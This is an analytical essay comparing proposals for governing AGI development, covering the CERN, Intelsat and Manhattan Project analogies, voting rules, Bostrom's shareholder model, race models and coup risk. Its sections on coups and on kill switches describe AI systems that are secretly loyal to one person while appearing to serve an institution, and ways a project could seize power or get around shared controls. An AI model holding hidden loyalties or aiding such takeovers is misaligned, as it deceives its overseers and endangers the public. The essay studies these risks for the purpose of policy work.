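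This answers the objection if the laboratory's purpose is research. The answer is weaker if Europe also expects the laboratory to protect its economy and security, because a government that needs a strong AI model soon will not be satisfied with a failed attempt, even an interesting one.

A consortium like CERN could also take years to set up. European governments met to plan CERN in December 1951, and its convention came into force nearly three years later. To avoid that delay, Petropoulos and colleagues propose a joint undertaking, an existing type of EU body. They cite EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, which began operating ten months after it was proposed. However, they also report that EuroHPC had only 36 staff at the end of 2023 because it struggled to recruit.

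Juijn and colleagues answer that a joint undertaking may set its own pay and hiring rules, and that EuroHPC adopted restrictive ones voluntarily. They budget an average of €500,000 a year for each of 3,000 employees. That is generous for a public laboratory, though they mention that Google DeepMind has offered top researchers millions of dollars in equity. They draw some hope from Britain's AI Safety Institute, which attracted well-known scientists, who then attracted others. But the institute was hiring people to test AI systems, and building a competitive system would require a much larger team.

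Both objections are easier to answer for MAGIC, because the ban would stop the competitors and leave researchers nowhere else to do such work. The difficulty would instead be getting governments to agree on the ban and enforce it while the companies were still racing.

### Secrecy against openness

Hausenloy and colleagues accept that broad membership conflicts with security. They propose that many countries join the ban but that only a few people have access to the research. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that such secrecy is possible. But there were Soviet spies inside the project, so it is better evidence that a country can keep secrets from its own public than from other countries.

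Petropoulos and colleagues would make openness the default. They would protect whistleblowers, publish parts of the internal audits and disclose what models can do, including models still in training. Only the more sensitive research would have stronger security. For that research, Juijn and colleagues aim at first for levels 3 and 4 on a five-level security scale from the think tank RAND. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable states, but only level 5 has a plausible chance of stopping their top-priority ones. Aschenbrenner worries about these top-priority operations, and Juijn and colleagues agree that the laboratory may need level 5 later.

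As its AI became more capable and more dangerous, the laboratory would keep more of its work secret, so the public would see less of it. Petropoulos and colleagues anticipate this and want a plan, written in advance, that adds new checks on the laboratory once its AI reaches specified levels of capability. This is a good idea, but the board would have to approve the plan, including any limits on the board's own power.

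### Persuading a superpower to join

Neither the United States nor China is a member of CERN, so CERN has never had to persuade a superpower to accept one vote among 25. MAGIC would need at least the United States, and in practice probably both. Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address political feasibility. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first banning large training runs at home, then turning those bans into a treaty. This sequence is possible, but it doesn't explain why the country with the leading companies would take the first step.

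One proposal suggests Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both powers. A neutral host might reassure each power that the other couldn't simply seize the laboratory. But Singapore is a small state and would be guarding the most valuable object in the world, so the members would have to trust one another not to take it by force.

Petropoulos and colleagues avoid the problem by inviting only countries that already trust each other. This makes their institution much easier to found, but it has no authority over the American and Chinese developers they consider untrustworthy. If a member misbehaves, the others could suspend its vote, restrict its access to sensitive technology or expel it. Those penalties might work against a middle-sized European state, but they would matter less to a superpower with its own chips and companies, which could probably build advanced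 AI without the consortium. To join, a superpower would also want much more voting power than other members, as the United States had in Intelsat.

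## Historical precedent: consortia modelled on Intelsat

When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its allies joined anyway. Nine years later a new agreement limited its share to 40 per cent. This makes Intelsat a better precedent than CERN for a consortium that a superpower might agree to lead. It is much less certain that partners in an AI consortium could reduce the leader's power in the same way.

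### How the United States came to share control

In 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, told regulators that it planned a global satellite system. Officials expected AT&T to serve mainly rich countries, but they also wanted coverage in developing countries, where the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with a mandate to build a global network with other countries. Telecommunications carriers owned half its shares and the public owned the rest. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

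Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Comsat held the American stake and managed the system. Members put in capital, paid to use the satellites, and received a return on their investment. They also had free access to all the inventions and technical data.

Votes depended on expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. New members could take at most 17 per cent of the votes, and Forethought reports that this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent. (The figures don't quite fit, since reducing 60.1 by 17 per cent gives 49.9.)

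For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed the support of partners with another 12.5 per cent of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over budgets, contracts, launches or the satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions, but couldn't block them if Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

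The partners could see much of what Intelsat did and could sometimes block the United States, but they couldn't replace Comsat as manager until the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) came into force on 12 February 1973. The agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system, transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

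The United States had promised in 1964 to renegotiate in exchange for getting favourable interim terms quickly. American negotiators expected their technological lead to shrink and cared most about controlling the early decisions, especially which kind of satellite to use. They also tried to make the interim terms last as long as possible.

Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. The American government helped by prohibiting launches of non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States from 1965, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. Regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. In 2001 the member governments turned Intelsat into a private company. ITSO, an intergovernmental body with 149 members, now supervises its public-service obligations.

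### AI as commercial infrastructure

Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill argue in their 2025 report for Forethought that the Manhattan Project and CERN are incomplete models because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, as they did satellites. A government that owns part of a commercial network can expect a financial return and a say in the network's development, which gives allies a reason to join even on unequal terms. The potential profits from AGI are much larger than those from satellites, so even a small share could be worth an enormous amount.

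Hadshar and MacAskill also use Intelsat to show that governments can agree quickly. The founders signed the interim agreements only two years after Congress created Comsat, because they negotiated in a small group and left the hardest questions for later. Intelsat also influenced which technology was adopted. AT&T was working on a lower-orbit system that would have required many satellites and expensive ground stations, but Intelsat chose satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which suited poorer countries better. Hadshar and MacAskill hope that an AI consortium could similarly favour safe and useful applications.

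Intelsat could remain commercial partly because armed forces built their own satellite systems for secret communications. The military uses of AGI would be harder to separate, since a system that can design medicines and write software may also be able to plan a cyberattack. Even with satellites, American arms-export rules made it difficult for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military projects. To address this, Forethought proposes admitting few countries, perhaps only the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

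A commenter worried that a multinational project would spread the technology. Forethought replied that members needn't share everything the way Intelsat's members did, and that some spread might be good because it would reduce concentration of power. But partners who can't examine the technology will find it harder to judge whether the manager is running the project safely.

A more serious difference is how bargaining power would change over time. Europe's position in the satellite negotiations was weak in 1964, but everyone expected it to improve. In AI, allies have considerable power now because no one can yet replace ASML in the Netherlands or TSMC in Taiwan in the chip supply chain. Forethought acknowledges that this dependence could end once the United States builds its own chip industry or has enough chips to develop AGI. It also concedes that the United States may be less willing to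 trade away future influence if its dominance is growing.

The 1973 agreement is therefore evidence that a leader may accept less power when it expects to lose its advantage anyway. It offers little evidence of how a leader would act if it had just gained a decisive advantage. Intelsat also could never have helped one member overpower the others, so its rules did not have to prevent that.

### A monopoly with a barrier to dictatorship

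MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, turns the precedent into a detailed design. He thinks most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on AGI development, even a brief one, and a barrier that prevents the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

As with MAGIC, the monopoly is meant to let the project slow down safely, and MacAskill thinks even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable. The monopoly would also make the weights easier to protect. He would have the consortium fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This might bring AGI sooner, but he would accept that in exchange for a larger lead and more freedom to stop.

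The monopoly carries a danger of dictatorship because it might become a world government. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) starts from the premise that whoever governs the first AGI project decides whom its AI obeys. If that AI quickly becomes superintelligent, the project might be able to disarm other countries and stop them from building their own. Its governing board would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had intended this.

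MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the possibility that a leader would want to make the project autocratic is a reason to prefer a coalition of democracies to one country or one company. In their simple illustrative model, each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting this. If four leaders would all have to cooperate, and their ambitions are independent, the chance that all four want it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

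The result depends on all four leaders being necessary. If one of them controls most of the data centres and can ignore the others, the chance is still 20 per cent. The leaders' ambitions also may not be independent, since political movements often spread across borders. A commenter on the note warns that factions within the democracies could try to capture the whole coalition.

MacAskill and Hadshar also defend leaving authoritarian countries out of formal control. They think adding these countries would increase moral diversity much less than replacing one ruler with a coalition that represents hundreds of millions of people. This is a reasonable argument against autocracy, but it gives Indians or Brazilians, who also live in democracies, little reason to accept exclusion from the founding group. MacAskill calls the membership unjust to most of the world but defends it as perhaps the only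 feasible way to get meaningful international control.

### Who would join, and what they would give up

MacAskill's consortium would have nine founders: the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which all matter to the semiconductor supply chain. Taiwan could invest but wouldn't be a founder, because he hopes leaving it out would make it easier for China to join later. The consortium would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

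Members would need the consortium's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ computing operations, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI agreement and MAGIC. They would also have to let inspectors check that the resulting AI couldn't do much to automate AI research. Countries outside the consortium that kept to the limit and didn't attack its members would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that the consortium wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade with the consortium.

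MacAskill expects the United States to gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips by joining. If it refused, allies could withhold chipmaking equipment or threaten to supply China. He admits that governments today would not come close to making such threats, but thinks they might act very differently if they believed AGI was close. Mild threats might also be enough, because the United States would give up relatively little under his proposal.

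According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the core idea is to give other countries influence over only a few decisions and leave daily management to the United States. This should keep the project from becoming as slow as MacAskill fears, but it also makes it very important which decisions are shared.

### What 52 per cent of the votes can do

The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. MacAskill reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Votes follow equity, except that companies get no votes. Weighted voting has precedents. *Lit review of some international organisations* traces it from commodity organisations after the First World War to the IMF and the World Bank.

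With 52 votes out of 100, the United States wins any decision that needs a simple majority. A two-thirds majority takes 66.7 votes, so it needs partners with another 14.7. The eight other founders together have just enough, but the United States could instead turn to countries that had bought shares. If China had bought 15 per cent, the two countries could reach two-thirds even if every other democratic founder objected.

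MacAskill's summary of the design includes a further protection against this. Major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), so any four can block one. But his draft treaty, at the end of the version of the same note on Forethought's site, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), requires only two-thirds of the votes. This omission could matter a great deal, because not all the shares carry votes.

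The draft doesn't specify whether unsold and non-voting shares count towards the total. If they don't, the American share of the votes rises:

| Shares that carry votes | Total votes | US share of the votes | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10 reserved for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23 for sale, because they are unsold or companies own them | 77 | 67.5% | None |
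| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | None |

In the last two cases the United States could make even major decisions alone, unless the treaty also required the founders' agreement. The third case could easily arise at the beginning, before anyone had bought the shares for sale. One carefully drafted sentence could fix this, but until then the founders' rule protects partners much more than the two-thirds rule does.

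MacAskill's draft treaty makes the following major decisions:

- which company develops the AI, and whether to transfer intellectual property to private companies
- limits on the AI's governing document, for instance to prevent loyalty to one country or person
- when to deploy a model or publish its weights
- whom to exclude from membership, and which outside countries are in good standing
- amendments to the treaty and enforcement of its rules

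All other decisions would need only a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. These presumably include the budget, the choice of managers, security, and when to start or pause a training run. Members would need a two-thirds vote to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which would set out in advance the safeguards the project needs as its AI improves. But if test results were ambiguous, the United States could probably decide how to interpret them.

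The partners would therefore gain a real veto over releasing a model and over whom it obeys, but they would have less power while the project was building it. It is unclear whether "deploy" includes using a model inside the project to do AI research, the use that OpenBrain hides from the British in *AI 2027*. If it doesn't, the partners might not get to vote until the intelligence explosion had begun.

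The other partners would also struggle to replace the company doing the work. If choosing a new one counts as a major decision, they can't do it without the United States, because they have at most 48 votes. The same is true of enforcement, so the United States could veto any penalty for its own violations. MacAskill's plan needs some protection that doesn't depend on a vote.

### Keys, switches and a seized data centre

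MacAskill proposes dividing control of the hardware and the weights among the founding countries. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. He would also encrypt the weights so that they could be decrypted only if two-thirds of the founding countries agreed.

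He suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest version, the secret key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one holder can't, because a single point is compatible with any key. MacAskill's rule would need a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine, so neither the United States alone nor any group of five founders could recover the key.

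This protects weights in storage, but a data centre normally has to decrypt them to run the AI, and half of the data centres would be in the United States. If the founders had unlocked a model for research, American troops could seize a working copy without needing a key. The partners would then have to use their kill switches before the Americans disabled the switches.

MacAskill suspects that the United States wouldn't accept switches of this kind. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If the United States broke the agreement, it would lose the partners' computing power but keep its own chips, which might be enough.

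The arrangement would also be temporary, as the draft treaty would require members to agree on permanent terms by 2045 or within five years of building AGI, whichever comes first. MacAskill and Hadshar favour an interim arrangement because people would know more when they negotiated the permanent terms and could use AI to help design better ones. But the United States might already have superintelligence when the talks began, and its partners' chip factories would probably matter less. The partners' influence would then depend on whether the switches and the divided weights still worked.

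MacAskill describes the design as a best guess that is almost certainly wrong in its details, and says he doesn't plan to pursue the research further. He has also become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the note, partly because he now gives more weight to a mild intelligence explosion and to companies solving alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Bostrom's alternative: shareholders around the world

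In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would keep companies in the lead. Governments would regulate them, perhaps very closely, and people, pension funds and states around the world would buy their shares. He thinks the present system already resembles this, and his practical advice is mainly to resist moves away from it, such as nationalisation.

His model works with one company or several, and he doesn't choose between them. In his single-company example, the United States helps "AGI Corp" get far ahead, perhaps by limiting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. Any foreign country could own a stake in the company up to some high limit, such as 20 per cent. The US government could still block unsafe training or products, but would promise not to nationalise the company or tax away its profits.

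Bostrom's objections to the other models are mostly about speed, money and incentives:

- A Manhattan Project would need huge public spending, antagonise existing companies and their investors, and exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the United States.
- A CERN would have many of the same problems, plus the familiar ones of secrecy and speed.
- An Intelsat would need a treaty and large government contributions. AI companies would probably rather run their own projects than work as its contractors.

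None of these would by itself stop other countries from building AGI, as the Soviet Union's rival to Intelsat shows. Bostrom argues that if governments became willing to ban projects that compete with an Intelsat-style one, they might also do so to protect a company with worldwide shareholders. But he allows that China might give up its own projects for a joint intergovernmental one and not for an American company. He also concedes that an Intelsat-style project could seem more legitimate and would spare foreign members American taxes on their profits.

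Bostrom compares the fairness of his model with that of a national project using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates about 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project in which all Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any. His model is slightly less unequal by this measure, though both figures are extremely high.

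Owning shares also doesn't always bring control. In Bostrom's example, a company has ordinary shares with one vote each and founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. If one share in every thousand were a founders' share, the founders would have just over half the votes. He stresses that the numbers are only illustrative and that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely. But today's founders have little reason to give up control, and they would most easily accept a version that gave the world the profits but not the votes.

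### Property rights and broken treaties

Bostrom trusts American property law more than American promises to other governments. Roosevelt and Churchill meant their Quebec partnership to outlast the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology it had helped develop. Even a Senate-ratified treaty gives foreign partners no remedy in American courts if Congress later passes a law overriding it. By contrast, the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and foreign shareholders can sue.

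This is a serious problem for MacAskill's plan, which depends on a treaty between a superpower and much weaker partners. Compensation is money, but the partners mainly want influence. In one of Bostrom's own examples, the United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux in the 1870s in violation of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. Similarly, a foreign shareholder deprived of its vote over superintelligence might eventually receive fair compensation, but long after the vote could have changed anything.

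Bostrom also wants wealthy and politically powerful people to invest, so that they have a personal reason to defend the company against seizure. That could protect it from a greedy government, but it might also protect it from one with good reasons to intervene, since the investors would lose money if officials shut down a dangerous project.

### Could shareholders stop a chief executive?

MacAskill and Hadshar doubt that corporate governance could restrain a company on the verge of superintelligence. They argue that its AI would by default obey either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. Even if it obeyed the governing bodies, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders or start ignoring everyone once the AI was powerful enough. Company law was never designed to govern political power. Shareholders' usual remedies are to vote, sue or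 sell, which don't work against someone who no longer needs investors or obeys courts.

Bostrom replies to similar objections in the discussion of his paper. He agrees that insiders sometimes exploit other shareholders, but says that officials, university heads and charity executives also abuse their positions, so critics would have to show that the problem is worse in companies. He adds that his model has two vetoes, because both the company and the host government can refuse to build or deploy an AI, whereas a government project has only one. Officials could also watch the company for signs of an attempted power grab.

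The two vetoes are useful against a reckless decision that needs both sides' approval, but less so against a chief executive who acts in secret, as in Kastner's scenario, or a president and chief executive working together. The government also has to keep enough power to stop the company while promising never to take it over. Bostrom would let officials shut down development on safety grounds, so they could still see and stop what the company was doing. But his promises to investors would make it harder for officials to replace the company's leaders if they lost confidence in them.

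MacAskill and Hadshar partly support Bostrom. They think a private company is less likely than a government project to become a world government, because the state has more force and can intervene. Like Aschenbrenner, they still prefer government leadership from the start to a hasty government takeover later. They think such a takeover would also leave out foreign partners.

Bostrom suggests reassuring foreign investors with a device much like MacAskill's kill switches. Data centres could be made to shut down unless enough countries in a group regularly sent them signed messages. Stopping the company might take two-thirds of the countries, so no single country could do it. This would check a chief executive as well as a president, if the countries noticed the danger in time and nobody had found a way around the switch.

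Bostrom doesn't claim that such measures remove the need for trust. If AI advances very quickly, he expects the outcome to depend more on the values and competence of the few people in important positions, because regulators won't keep up. When a commenter asked whether research on corruption could show if companies or governments behave worse, he doubted it would help much. He thought the choice might depend on whether one trusts the particular people likely to run the AI companies more than those likely to control a government project in the United States or China over the coming years.

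## Theory: one project compared with several

Some writers ask what changes when one project builds the most advanced AI instead of several, at first setting aside who is in charge. They reach different answers mainly because they study different dangers. A model of racing supports having fewer projects, while an analysis of coups supports having more. Work on international rivalry adds the risk that other countries might attack a national project before it finished.

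### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

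A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s to it, so it gains 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now 0.01 higher, so it loses 0.01 × ½. The gain and loss are equal when s is ½, so both teams settle on half of full safety, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

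With five teams, each would win only a fifth of the time, so it loses less by taking an extra risk. Safety falls to 1/5 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 per cent. In general, safety with n teams is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the risk of disaster in some other cases, calculated from the model's formulas with µ = 1.

| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity ½ | Five teams, enmity ½ |
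|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams increase the danger in every row of the table, and less enmity reduces it. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. With enmity 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3.

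Armstrong and colleagues' model supports Aschenbrenner's view that a project with a healthy lead can use some of it to improve safety. It also seems to count against Plan A, which publishes research and lets rivals catch up, because two teams that know they are evenly matched take no precautions in the model. But the teams in the model can't make agreements or inspect each other's precautions, and Plan A depends on both. Armstrong and colleagues mention that agreements could make everyone safer than the model predicts, and that secrecy could make such agreements harder to reach.

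Extra teams can occasionally reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, µ is 5 and enmity is ½, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge where having fewer would be safer.

In the model, a lone team has no rivals, so it chooses complete safety. It then never causes a disaster because complete precautions always work, which amounts to assuming that the leader is fully competent. A real project could still misunderstand its AI even if it took all the time it wanted.

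The model also has no variable for how the winner uses its power. It counts a working AI as a success whether the winner uses it to cure diseases or to become a dictator, and its enmity variable measures only how the teams feel about each other. The model therefore gives a reason to expect fewer accidents from a merged project, but it doesn't show that the people running the project can be trusted.

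### What merging the Western projects would change

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, covers racing, security and concentration of power. A merger would end most racing between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think that regulation could also restrain the companies and that competition sometimes makes AI safer. Competing companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to make safer products if customers can tell the difference. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out these benefits.

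A merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the companies' chips might give the United States a larger lead, which it could use to pause at the most dangerous point. But China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could also slow the American project. And if the government had founded the project to beat China, its leaders might find a pause politically difficult even with a large lead. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race.

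For someone who mainly fears loss of control, slower development might be the best reason to merge AI projects into one, as long as China didn't use the time to catch up.

A merged project would be easier to secure in some ways, because it would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might begin earlier. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, spies would have more employees and buildings to target. Forethought considers a merger more likely to keep the model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has exceptional resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal them. This weakens Aschenbrenner's case for a merger, because China is the thief he worries about most. Hadshar and Davidson don't see why the government couldn't secure several companies, though they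 say they aren't security experts.

They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove the rivals best able to recognise and expose wrongdoing. The merged project would also have less commercial pressure to sell its best AI, so everyone else would be left with weaker systems. And it would probably be closer to the government, because the president can give one project far more attention than he could give each of five. The government and the project would then be less able to check each other.

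Good design could reduce these problems. For example, the project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But the project's leaders could reverse this arrangement, whereas a company with strong competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

Forethought concludes that it is "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good because of concentration of power, but they call this guess very uncertain. They are more confident that nobody should be very sure a merger would be good. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters much more than the number of projects.

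Their guess depends partly on how likely they think misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. They put the chance below 10 per cent, lower than many others do. Someone with a higher estimate should care more about reducing racing, but wouldn't necessarily support a merger. Kokotajlo, for example, has a much higher estimate and prefers Plan A.

Hadshar and Davidson also list ways they could be wrong. Regulation might fail to stop companies from racing, or China might lack the chips to respond to a merger. They add that for either approach to go well, the US government must do its job well, as manager of a single project or as regulator of several. Choosing several companies therefore doesn't avoid the question of the government's competence, which Aschenbrenner leaves open.

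They disagree with Aschenbrenner that a single project is inevitable. The rising cost of training should reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If an AGI project cost $100 billion and the market was worth $250 billion, two projects could split the market and both make a profit. The government could also meet its security needs through contracts.

A stronger reason to expect a single winner is that the first project to automate AI research might leave everyone else behind. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. (Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips.) This could limit the leader's advantage without slowing its progress, but only if the government could still enforce the requirement.

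### When a few people have the best AI

Forethought's 2025 report on coups, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three risk factors. AI that replaced soldiers and officials could be openly loyal to one person. AI could also be secretly loyal to someone while appearing to serve an institution. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's.

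Exclusive access to the best AI makes AI with personal or hidden loyalties more dangerous because it weakens the people who might resist. A leader with that access would have better political and technical advice than the legislators, judges and auditors meant to restrain him, and they might not see through his arguments for having the state's AI answer to him personally. Inspectors looking for hidden loyalties would also have to use weaker AI than the people hiding them. Outsiders might not know how far behind they were, because when the report appeared companies didn't have to disclose what their internal AI could do.

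Having several projects solves only part of this problem. Within each project, access to the AI is likely to narrow as it becomes too dangerous to share widely and takes over the work of human researchers. If five companies each had one person in full control of their best AI, those five people could restrain one another, but their employees couldn't restrain them. Forethought considers the risk serious even with several projects, but significantly higher with only one.

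Heads of state and chief executives are both threats because they could use their existing legitimate authority to demand exclusive access to advanced AI. A chief executive can say that the access will make him more productive, and employees would find it hard to refuse. A head of state can appeal to national security, and also has a claim to command the armed forces. The AI Futures team's estimate of 2 to 20 per cent covers only a lone chief executive, so it leaves out much of this danger. Moving AI from a company to the government changes who could abuse it, and also gives power to the national project's director. In a short story in the coup report, the director of a US national project overthrows the president.

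Forethought advises governments to avoid merging projects unless merging is necessary to reduce other risks, and to build protection against coups into any plan for a merger. It also recommends that companies share their capabilities with people inside and outside the government, and that legislators from every major party receive information about those capabilities. It advises armed forces to develop their systems using AI from several independent projects, so that one hidden loyalty can't affect all the systems. A country that had merged its projects would have to rely on foreign AI to follow this last recommendation.

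Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. They reply that removing some of them would require other people's consent, and that many potential usurpers would act only if an easy chance arose. This is plausible, but it is less reassuring about a leader who has planned to seize power from the start.

Hadshar has since put more emphasis on ways power could become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she describes a country that still holds elections, but the elections no longer decide much. Parties use biased AI from large companies to help choose their candidates, and most people live on payments from the state. A small group decides foreign policy and shapes what voters believe. Citizens can't threaten to strike because nobody needs their work.

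Spreading power among several companies doesn't guarantee that the public has any control over them. Hadshar wants legislators, judges and journalists, not only the executive, to have advanced AI. She is also sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI and prefers an Intelsat-style body that hires several competing developers.

### How other countries might respond

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions behind the argument for racing. One is Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping that a cyberattack or a limited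 conventional strike wouldn't lead to nuclear war.

The American leader's good character would do little to prevent this, because Chinese officials couldn't be sure that the leader's intentions were peaceful, or that a successor's would be. Katzke and Futerman add that supporters of an American lead have given Chinese officials reason to worry. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

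Better security wouldn't solve the problem either. If China could steal the project's work, it could keep up, and the United States would lose its lead. If it couldn't, it would have a stronger reason to attack. Strict security would probably also mean putting more of the project in one place, where a single strike could do more damage. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the project to avoid a serious risk of war:

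- China doesn't realise how important superintelligence is, in which case the United States has no need to race.
- The United States keeps its progress secret, which would be difficult because of the huge data centres and the electricity they use.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, in which case the race is too close for the United States to slow down for safety.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope the threat of sabotage will deter countries from trying to dominate the world with AI. They also warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

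In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure that anyone would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is unclear whether a cyberattack could stop a large project. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion. They compare this to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over a threatening change in the balance of power.

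The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a nuclear arsenal. If he is right, China would have less reason to attack an American project. The United States would also have less reason to rush into one, because coming second would be less dangerous.

The objection about harmless-looking research applies better to companies than to a national project. A company training a new model could be trying to sell more subscriptions, but a government that merges its leading companies in the name of military superiority has made its military purpose public. Keeping the companies separate might therefore delay an attack, but it wouldn't remove the motive, because Chinese officials could reasonably expect the US government to take over whichever company succeeded.

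### Whether each country should hold back

Katzke and Futerman think that countries could avoid a race, because each would be better off holding back if it expected the other to do the same. They illustrate this with invented payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. A country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table reverses these last two numbers, but the argument needs them this way round.)

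Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so even very imperfect inspections could be good enough.

This result depends heavily on the low value of winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, a government would have to be at least 50 per cent sure that its rival would not race before holding back itself. If it were more than 10, the two countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does.

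Katzke and Futerman give winning a low value because they think it could lead to war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home. The few people in control of an American superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of America too. Their model names no leader, but the value of winning still depends on trust, because someone who trusts those few people to keep the AI under control and then share power will value winning much more highly.

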